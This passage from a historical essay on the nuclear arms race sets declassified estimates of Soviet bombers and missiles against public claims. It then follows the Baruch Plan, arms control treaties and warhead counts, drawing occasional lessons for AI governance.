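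The technical appeal of the problem is the weakest explanation for the government's decisions. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb more than a year before anyone had the "sweet" design. The appeal better explains the behaviour of scientists, including the curiosity that Rotblat described and Oppenheimer's change of mind. Oppenheimer's remark needs some caution, though, because he made it at a hearing over his security clearance, where his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges and he had good reason to present it as a technical judgement. Bethe, who had also opposed the crash programme, joined the work after the new design appeared, but by then the United States was fighting in Korea and he believed that the Soviet Union could build the weapon too.

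## Declassified intelligence compared with what the public was told

When Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. Over the next twelve years, American presidents needed to know how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union already had, and their advisers often had to guess. Their guesses are recorded in National Intelligence Estimates, secret papers in which the CIA and the intelligence staffs of the armed forces and other departments gave a joint judgement and noted their disagreements. The government has since declassified many of these papers, so we can compare what analysts believed with what politicians told the public, and both with what the Soviet Union turned out to have. This is a good test of the rival claim, since a rival's programme can force a country to build only if it exists or the country believes it does.

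### The bomber gap

The scare over Soviet bombers began with an air display in 1955, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history that reprints many of the estimates. The Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten new jet bombers, called Bisons, past the reviewing stand several times in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, because some aircraft are always out of service, inferred that the Soviet Union might own 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons that existed.

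In March 1956 analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a slower, propeller-driven heavy bomber. They expected it to have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by the middle of 1959. In 1957 they forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by the middle of 1960.

The army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote. The evidence pointed to a steady output of two or three Bisons a month, but the Soviet Union would need to add more than ten a month to reach 500 by mid-1960. Three a month over those 45 months would add 135, for a total of 175. The army suggested a range of 180 to 500.

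Even 180 was too high. By 1958 analysts believed that Bison production had virtually stopped, and they estimated that there were 100 to 125 Bisons and Bears combined. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in its long-range bomber force. The analysts thought Soviet leaders were dissatisfied with the Bison, which could not reliably reach the United States and return, and increasingly confident in their missiles.

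Meanwhile the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* compares this fleet with the 93 Bison heavy bombers the Soviet Union produced in total. The comparison is uneven, because the American figure evidently includes medium bombers, and the Soviet Union had about 1,350 of those in 1958. Belfield is right, though, that the Soviet lead in heavy bombers was imaginary.

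### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a warhead to another continent in about half an hour, and in the 1950s nobody had a defence against it. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957. Several weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite (RealClearHistory, *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare*, 2021).

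These events changed the estimates quickly. In March 1957 American analysts had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM, and thought it could probably have one ready in 1960 or 1961. In December they expected the Soviet Union to have its first ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

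But the rocket, which Western analysts called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. According to the CIA, it was twice the size of the American Atlas and burned a supercooled fuel that crews could not store on board. Soviet leaders decided to wait for its successor, the SS-7, and only four SS-6 launchers became operational. The CIA dates these launchers to mid-1960. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* puts the first missile on duty in January 1960 and counts only two by the end of that year. The United States had its first operational Atlas in September 1959 and 18 of them in 1960. The Soviet Union never had more ICBMs in place than the United States during the supposed gap.

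Analysts kept pushing back the date when they expected a Soviet missile build-up, but they still expected one. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA had predicted a year earlier that the Soviet Union would have 150 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, while the army and navy had predicted 50 and the air force 200. The public heard similar numbers. The NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), an agency official's recollections, describes press reports that said the Soviet Union had hundreds of operational launchers and the United States had none.

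In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet long-range missile launchers. An internal paper from that summer, which the State Department has published, reported that opinions within the government ranged from "a few" to 125 and described 50 to 100 as probably too high. On 21 September analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 in a document published by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

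| Date | Estimate or public claim | Actual Soviet force | American force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | Estimate: 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built; about 100 Bears in service | More than 2,500 bombers of all types by 1957 | CIA; *Are you really in a race?* for the American figure |
| 1957 | Estimate: 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960 | As above | As above | CIA |
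| December 1957 | Estimate: 500 ICBMs possible between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 36 launchers by 1962 | About 40 ICBMs in 1961 | CIA; *Are you really in a race?* for the American figure |
| November 1959 | Khrushchev: one factory made more than 250 ICBMs in a year | None on duty until January 1960 | First Atlas missiles operational | CIA; Arms Control Association |
| 1960 | American press: hundreds of operational launchers | 2 ICBMs at the end of the year | 18 Atlas missiles | NSA; Arms Control Association; CIA |
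| June 1961 | Estimate: 50–100 launchers | At most 4 SS-6 launchers | About 40 ICBMs | State Department; CIA; *Are you really in a race?* |
| September 1961 | Estimate: 10–25 launchers; air force, about 50 | 4 SS-6 launchers | About 40 ICBMs | State Department; CIA; *Are you really in a race?* |

### Ellsberg's four missiles

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded mainly by the air force. RAND's analysts feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer there. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join the generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect from it.

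In his memoir, which Belfield quotes, Ellsberg recalls learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had "exactly four" ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, while the United States had about forty. Belfield attributes the Soviet number to the June 1961 intelligence estimate, but the official figure that month was 50 to 100 launchers. By September it had fallen to 10 to 25, still more than four.

The September estimate was a range partly because analysts thought they had good coverage of just over half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. At the low end, they supposed that the Soviet Union could fire only a token salvo, from a few launchers at the Tyuratam test range and at one operational base, perhaps Plesetsk. At the high end, they allowed for a few more bases that they might have missed. Ellsberg's figure of four matches the number of SS-6 launchers now given in the CIA's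 history. He may have heard how many launchers the photographs confirmed, or he may have misremembered the later count as the estimate. The true number depends a little on the date and on what one counts, because two of the four pads at Plesetsk seem to have become ready only in July 1961, and the test range had another pad that crews could have used in a war.

The difference matters little to his main point. Twenty-five launchers would have been fewer than the American total, and every agency except the air force agreed in September that the Soviet ICBMs were only a limited threat to American nuclear forces, although the missiles could still have destroyed several cities.

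Ellsberg also came to doubt that Soviet leaders were bent on world conquest as Hitler had been, because the Soviet Union had passed up its one chance, between 1959 and 1962, to build a force that could disarm the United States. This inference is weaker than his arithmetic, since a government with aggressive plans might also have declined to spend heavily on a missile as clumsy as the SS-6 when a better one was on the way.

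### Honest mistakes

Soviet secrecy left analysts with few weapons they could count. A CIA (1975) essay describes the missile dispute as the result of an "information gap of major proportions", which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed only in late 1961. Until then, analysts reasoned from what they thought the Soviet Union ought to want. In their March 1956 estimate, they acknowledged relying partly on their judgement of how Soviet leaders would see their own needs. They assumed those leaders would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces, which would take hundreds of bombers, but warned that they could not be confident in the forecast.

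Readers of the 1958 estimate could easily mistake its calculation of what Soviet factories could do for a prediction. Analysts wrote that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They explained in a footnote that they had picked these totals arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and were not estimating what the Soviet Union would probably want or have. The Arms Control Association thinks the missile gap came mostly from comparing the missiles the Soviet Union could build with those the United States planned to build. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates did not tell Congress until January 1960 that he was now presenting what the Soviet Union probably would do.

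A lack of evidence was also hard to interpret. In a 1960 estimate in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts reported that an exhaustive review had failed to establish the facts of Soviet ICBM production. They still advised planners to assume that the first missiles had been ready by 1 January 1960. That date was almost exactly right, but the large build-up they expected to follow did not come for years. An honest analyst had reason to err on the high side, because overestimating the Soviet force would waste money, while underestimating it might mean losing American bombers in a surprise attack.

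### Who gained from high numbers

The air force regularly gave higher estimates of Soviet missile strength than other agencies, a pattern that honest caution doesn't explain. In late 1957 it expected the Soviets to have 500 ICBMs by 1960, while the CIA expected 100. In September 1961, even with satellite photographs available, the air force still believed there were about 50 launchers and predicted 250 by mid-1963. The air force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet force helped justify its budget. Gresham, writing in a popular history magazine, reports that the head of its Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the United States eventually built.

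The army and navy competed with the air force for money, and low estimates of Soviet forces served their interests. Their forecasts were more accurate, but this doesn't show that they were more honest. The Arms Control Association says it is difficult to reach firm conclusions about the air force's motives. Air force officers may have sincerely believed the figures that helped them.

Military contractors had a similar interest. The Arms Control Association points out that the government often hires companies to assess foreign weapons when those companies could win contracts to counter them. This is a fair criticism of how officials gather advice, but the air force's own forecasts are more direct evidence about the missile gap.

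Eisenhower had asked a committee of outside experts for a second opinion on how to get earlier warning of a Soviet attack and protect civilians. The committee gave him the secret Gaither Report in November 1957, a month after Sputnik. It warned that the United States was becoming dangerously vulnerable and called for more missiles and a costly programme of fallout shelters. Its contents soon leaked, and newspapers told readers that survival required enormous spending on arms. Eisenhower rejected many of the proposals, which made it easier for Democrats to accuse him of complacency.

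John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. That October he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The statement was false, but the CIA forecast that year that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs by mid-1961, and the United States had only 18 in service in 1960. Kennedy had received official briefings that were less alarming than his speeches, but he preferred the air force's numbers. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, suggests comparing his speeches before and after one of these briefings to see whether he toned down his claims. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how far he believed them.

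RealClearHistory states that the missile gap influenced the election, which Kennedy won by about 0.2 per cent of the popular vote. With a margin that small, almost any issue could have decided it, and nobody can separate the missile gap's effect from those of religion, the economy or the televised debates.

### Khrushchev's bluff

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. Late in 1958 a Soviet official claimed that ICBMs were in series production. In February 1959 Khrushchev said his country had organised their mass production, and in November he announced that a single factory had made more than 250 in the past year. He also boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

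Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel on the Soviet General Staff who spied for the West, gave a similar explanation in the spring of 1961. He told his contacts that the claims were all bluff, meant to make Western governments plan as if the Soviet Union were already very strong. He warned that this would change in two or three years.

The bluff worked because American analysts could not check it and Sputnik had shown that Soviet rockets were powerful. It may have won Khrushchev some respect in the short term. But it helped the Americans who wanted more missiles, and it left the Soviet Union facing a much larger American force than it might have otherwise. A rival's statements are therefore poor evidence about a race, even when the rival seems to be admitting something against its own interest.

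### What Eisenhower kept secret

From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from a height that Soviet fighters could not reach. The photographs helped discredit the "bomber gap", the belief that the Soviet Union had more long-range bombers than the United States. By the late 1950s, U-2 pilots were looking for missile bases and finding none in operation. Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he did not publish the photographs to support his view.

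He had several reasons. Publishing the pictures would have meant publicly admitting that the flights violated Soviet airspace. It would have humiliated Khrushchev, who knew about the flights from radar but didn't want to reveal that he couldn't stop them. It would also have shown Soviet planners what the cameras could see, and so what they needed to hide.

The photographs could not have settled the argument anyway, because they covered only part of the country and critics could reply that the missiles were somewhere else. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. One of his targets was Plesetsk, then the country's only operational ICBM base, according to the CIA. The Soviet government put Powers on trial, so the flights were no longer secret, but Eisenhower still lacked the picture he most needed. The first successful photographic satellite flew that August.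 Day notes that only a later mission, in late 1961, proved definitively that no large missile force was hidden in Siberia.

In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, Eisenhower said that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap looked like another. He was right, but the public had to take his word for it. Secrecy also kept the truth from many people inside the government who had spent years planning for the missile gap. Belfield reports that the estimate that disproved the gap was classified above "Top Secret", so they could not read it.

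### Gilpatric's speech

Kennedy's government decided to expose the bluff. On 21 October 1961 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. He did not describe the satellites, but Soviet leaders could tell that the Americans now knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

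Belfield, following Ellsberg, thinks Gilpatric's speech did harm. Khrushchev had threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would have endangered the Western position in Berlin. He withdrew that deadline on 17 October at a congress of the Soviet Communist Party, and Gilpatric embarrassed him four days later, while the congress was still in session. Belfield says the Soviets immediately responded with two nuclear tests, one of them the largest explosion ever made. He adds that the speech may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later by persuading Soviet leaders that Kennedy was a reckless militarist.

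Khrushchev had told the congress about the coming giant test on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech can't have caused the test. It is more plausible that the speech influenced his decision to put missiles in Cuba. In September 1961 American analysts believed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Such missiles could reach much of the United States from Cuba, so putting them there was a quick way to make up for his lack of ICBMs once the bluff had failed. But the evidence Lebow describes suggests that Khrushchev also feared an American invasion of the island, and no document shows how much weight he gave to the speech.

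### Selling and attacking the bomb

Governments also used propaganda, in the neutral sense, to change how people felt about nuclear weapons. The US civil defence agency's film *Duck and Cover*, released in early 1952, starred a cartoon turtle who retreats into his shell. It taught schoolchildren to drop to the floor and cover their heads at the flash of an atomic bomb. This could protect people from burns and flying glass if they were some distance from the explosion, but it was useless to anyone near the centre. Critics have argued that such films made nuclear war seem survivable and so made the weapons more acceptable. The films may also have frightened children by telling them that an attack could come at any moment. Millions of pupils saw *Duck and Cover*, but audience figures don't show which effect was stronger.

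Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace campaign began with a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The US Information Agency then sent exhibitions about the peaceful atom around the world. The proposal helped to create the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but it also drew attention away from the rapidly growing American nuclear stockpile.

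There is some evidence that exhibitions changed public opinion in Japan. In 1954, fallout from the Castle Bravo test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and set off a national campaign against nuclear weapons. American officials and a leading newspaper responded with popular exhibitions, and American surveys in the later 1950s found that far fewer Japanese people associated the atom with harm. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the exhibitions and how much from fading memories of the accident. People could also welcome nuclear power stations while still opposing the bomb.

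The most ambitious campaign against the bomb was the Stockholm Appeal of March 1950, in which a Soviet-backed peace movement called for an absolute ban on atomic weapons and said that the first government to use them should be treated as a war criminal. The movement's president, the physicist Frédéric Joliot, had refused to join Szilárd's secrecy pact in 1939. The appeal suited the Soviet Union, which had tested its first bomb only the previous August, was far behind the United States, and kept building bombs while its supporters collected signatures.

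The organisers claimed about 500 million signatures, including those of almost the entire adult population of the Soviet Union. The total shows how well Communist parties could organise, but it is weak evidence that the appeal persuaded people, because Soviet citizens could not safely refuse to sign and many signatories elsewhere already opposed the bomb. American officials still took the campaign seriously. Secretary of State Dean Acheson denounced it as a propaganda trick, and the Justice Department prosecuted the Black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, whose organisation had circulated the appeal, for failing to register as a foreign agent. A judge acquitted him in 1951. Soviet backing does not make the signatories' fear of nuclear war less reasonable, just as the air force's interest in high numbers did not by itself make those numbers wrong.

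### Were the sprints against imaginary rivals?

Belfield argues that the Manhattan Project and the US missile build-up were both sprints against rivals who were not sprinting. Germany had decided against a crash programme for the bomb in 1942, and in his account the Soviet Union decided against building up its ICBMs in 1958. Intelligent, well-meaning experts believed these rivals were racing, and without their advocacy and labour the United States would probably not have sprinted. Sprinting mainly brought dangerous weapons forward, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. Belfield wrote this as a warning to people who work on AI. He advises experts to make sure they are in a race before they join one, and to be wary when others use secrecy to convince them that they are in one.

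Belfield's case about missiles is stronger on deployment than on development. The United States put ICBMs into service faster because it feared a Soviet force that did not exist. But the American programme to develop them had been a top national priority since 1955. By Belfield's timeline, the first American ICBM test, which failed, took place in June 1957, before the successful Soviet test and five months before the Gaither Report. The Soviet Union also tested a working ICBM before the United States did, so it had certainly been racing to invent the weapon. Belfield identifies a sprint by peak spending of 0.4 per cent of national income in a year, a level the Manhattan Project reached, but he does not show that missile spending reached it.

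The Soviet decision of 1958 also looks more like a postponement than a refusal. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders chose in about 1958 to deploy only a few first-generation ICBMs while pressing ahead with a better missile. By 1962 the Soviet Union had 36 launchers. A later estimate, in a copy published by The Black Vault, put the total at 1,527 in October 1972.

This growth does not by itself refute Belfield. The American build-up may have caused much of it through a *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. The Soviet humiliation over Cuba probably added to the pressure. But work on the second Soviet missile had begun before the United States had any ICBMs in service, so American restraint would probably have delayed the Soviet force and made it smaller, but not prevented it.

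Readers who replied to Belfield also accused him of hindsight, because nobody at the time could be sure what the rival was doing. Belfield accepts that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible, but replies that better information would still have been valuable and that neither programme stopped when it arrived. This reply is convincing for missiles. In September 1961 American analysts told their government that the missile gap did not exist, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

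The other objection was that two chosen cases can't show whether people usually exaggerate a rival's progress. Belfield agrees. He says he meant to offer a cautionary tale and would like someone else to find out whether mistaken sprints are more common than mistaken failures to sprint. He lists other false alarms, such as Soviet fears of an American biological weapons programme that President Nixon had ended, but also mentions errors in the other direction. Before the Soviet test of August 1949, some American officials expected the Soviet Union to need ten years or more to build an atomic bomb, and the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

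American analysts overestimated Soviet ICBMs in the 1950s and underestimated them in the 1960s. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that in the 1960s they failed to recognise the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed the American missile force. They may have overcorrected after the missile gap, or found it hard to believe that a poorer country would spend so much. Anyone who drew only Belfield's lesson from 1961, that alarming estimates tend to be false, would have been wrong about the following decade.

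## What treaties and warhead counts show about slowing the race

The world had no nuclear warheads in 1944, about 70,300 in 1986 and about 12,200 today, and only nine countries own any. People who cite the nuclear arms race as proof that nobody can stop a dangerous technology are usually thinking of its first four decades. Governments also signed treaties that banned some tests, some defences and a whole class of missile, but it is harder to say how much of the decline in warheads those treaties caused.

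### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee to study how the world could control atomic energy. His deputy, Dean Acheson, led it with David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Their consultants, led by Oppenheimer, set out a plan in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

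The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they don't. A reactor that generates power can also produce plutonium for bombs. The consultants thought that if countries ran such reactors themselves, no system of inspection could give reasonable security against their diverting the plutonium.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own every "dangerous" activity, meaning any that solved one of the three main problems of making a weapon: obtaining the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and making the bomb itself. The Authority would therefore own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and only its scientists could study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research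 reactors, and power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, which was treated to make it unsuitable for bombs.

International ownership would make cheating much easier to detect. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what the uranium is for, as they would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes. Some proposals to verify AI agreements would track chips for a similar reason.

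The plan had technical weaknesses. The consultants calculated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about another kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the Authority would have had to run about half the world's nuclear power. Experts at the time believed that denaturing was technically possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that it is not.

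President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original report as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. But Baruch wanted violators punished, and in his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that no country should be able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect them.

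The speech also proposed that countries first agree on a charter for the Authority. One of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. It would then take over dangerous activities in stages. The United States would wait until the whole system was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of its existing ones. Baruch explained that a country giving up such a weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

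### Why the plan failed

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits near the beginning, while the United States could go on making bombs almost until the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Soviet leaders also feared that inspectors would find targets for American bombers, and that the United States would in practice control an agency of the United Nations, where it and its allies had most of the votes.

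Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months. They would consider how to make sure everyone obeyed only after that, according to OSTI's *International control*. Each order suited the country that proposed it, because only the United States had bombs to destroy.

Baruch made the veto his main quarrel with Gromyko, although Wallace and others thought it hardly mattered, since other countries could respond to a great power's violation of the treaty as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules said. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that Baruch seemed to treat the slightest suggested change as an outrage, and that most of the commission's twelve members opposed his demand for an immediate vote. In December ten members approved his proposals,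 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents which show that Moscow's position moved a little. In November 1946 Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for omitting international control, and Stalin let him add a call for permanent inspection bodies. The historian David Holloway warns that this does not mean either man wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

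Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Because only one side had the bomb, carrying out the plan's steps in any order would have favoured one side or the other. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed intolerably dangerous to Moscow. Neither government wanted a deal badly enough to accept these risks. Many American officials expected the United States to stay ahead for years, partly because General Groves believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more competent policymaking would have saved the plan. They think saving it would have taken something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or equal military power on both sides.

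Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues that has a different emphasis. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A fairer plan might have succeeded if that was the main obstacle, but not if Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the terms. He began his crash programme ten months before Baruch's speech, which suggests that he did, but this was just after Hiroshima, when nobody had offered him any terms. One failed negotiation can't settle the question, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case.

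Some people wanted to use force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for attacking before it was too late, according to a member of his audience. But the American public was tired of war, military planners did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were, and the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

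### Counting warheads

| Date | Nuclear warheads in the world | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1947 | 13, all American | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| 1949 | More than 100 | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| 1959 | More than 10,000 | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| 1986 | About 70,300 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | About 12,330 | L'Orient Today |
| Early 2026 | About 12,190 | Kristensen and colleagues |

The peak and the latest total come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. The total has fallen by 83 per cent since 1986, but it includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. The *military stockpile* excludes these and includes only warheads that armed forces could use. *Deployed* warheads are those in the stockpile that are already on missiles or at bases with aircraft that can carry them.

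| Early 2026 | Total inventory | Military stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 370 | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 510 | 510 | about 12 |
| World | 12,187 | 9,745 | 4,012 |

The total number of nuclear warheads fell by 144 in a year while the number of usable warheads rose by 141, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the rise was the ninth in a row. The total still falls only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads.

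These figures are estimates, and the agreement between sources is weaker evidence because the sources are connected. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the same total as the Federation's count, but Kristensen and Korda are also that count's lead authors. The Ban Monitor's publisher works with the Federation.

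The number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown much more slowly than President Kennedy feared. In March 1963, when there were four, he told reporters that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and had reason to stress the danger, so his forecast is a poor guide to what would have happened without treaties. Still, most countries with the industry and scientists to build a bomb don't have one.

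### What each treaty limited

| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked | What it left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each country's own instruments, such as air samplers | Underground tests; making warheads |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Barred members from acquiring nuclear weapons, except the five that had tested one before 1967 | International inspectors check nuclear material in the other countries | The five arsenals, apart from a promise to negotiate; countries that never joined |
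| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, to defend against long-range missiles; cut to one site in 1974 | Satellites and other national means | Missiles and warheads for attack |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections at bases and factory gates | Missiles on ships and aircraft; the warheads taken off the missiles |
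| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers | Exchanges of data, inspections, satellites | Short-range weapons; warheads in storage |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers | Data twice a year; up to 18 inspections a year | Short-range weapons; warheads in storage |

Governments mostly agreed to limit only what they could check. In 1963 negotiators hoped to ban all nuclear tests, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev would allow three, so the treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

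Under the NPT, countries run their own nuclear plants and inspectors check them, an arrangement the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had rejected. As they had feared, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But of the about 190 countries that have joined, only a handful are known to have sought weapons in secret. Inspection has worked better than the consultants expected, probably because most members had their own reasons not to build a bomb.

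The ABM Treaty limited missile defences because a better defence encourages a larger attack force. A country that wants to be sure 100 of its warheads would get through needs only 100 if its rival has no defence, but 200 if the rival can shoot down half of them. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides then fitted their missiles with several warheads, and the world's total number of warheads kept rising for another 14 years.

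The INF Treaty went further, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

Russia kept very close to the limits of New START. In September 2022 it declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the maximum, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty did not cover the 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range warheads that American intelligence thought Russia also had. It also counted each bomber as a single warhead, however many it could carry. Kristensen and colleagues instead count the weapons kept at bomber bases, so their figures for deployed warheads exceed 1,550 for both Russia and the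 United States.

### The end of New START

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits the size of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

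One immediate effect was that outsiders lost information. Kristensen and Korda point out that treaty declarations used to provide official figures for deployed long-range weapons, which outsiders must now estimate. Governments are also publishing less about the rest of their arsenals. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 usable warheads, 200 more than Kristensen and Korda estimate. That month the State Department reported no sign of a large increase in Russia's shorter-range warheads.

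Russia and the United States could each deploy more warheads quickly. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that Russia could put more warheads on each missile as it modernises its forces, and that the United States could load more onto existing launchers or bring empty launchers back into use. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, more than it has deployed, so it would not need to make new ones.

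New missiles will take longer. The next American intercontinental missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late. China, which New START never covered, already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either country, but far fewer warheads.

### Why the numbers fell

Kristensen and colleagues argue that most of the decline in warheads happened in the 1990s, not under recent treaties, although officials often credit arms control agreements for it. That timing best fits the end of the Cold War. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, made a similar announcement eight days later, and the two leaders did this without signing a treaty or arranging inspections.

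But treaties achieved some things that the political thaw alone probably would not have. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including hundreds of SS-20s built within the previous decade. It seems unlikely to have scrapped nearly new missiles without a promise that the Americans would scrap theirs and a way to check that they did.

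Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, may explain why neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked the other with nuclear weapons, but it doesn't explain well why they built so many. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from extra warheads, yet both kept building until they had tens of thousands. Fujimoto and Benz write that arms control has demonstrably made war less likely. Their history shows that treaties removed weapons, but not how much of any reduction in the risk of war came from treaties rather than deterrence.

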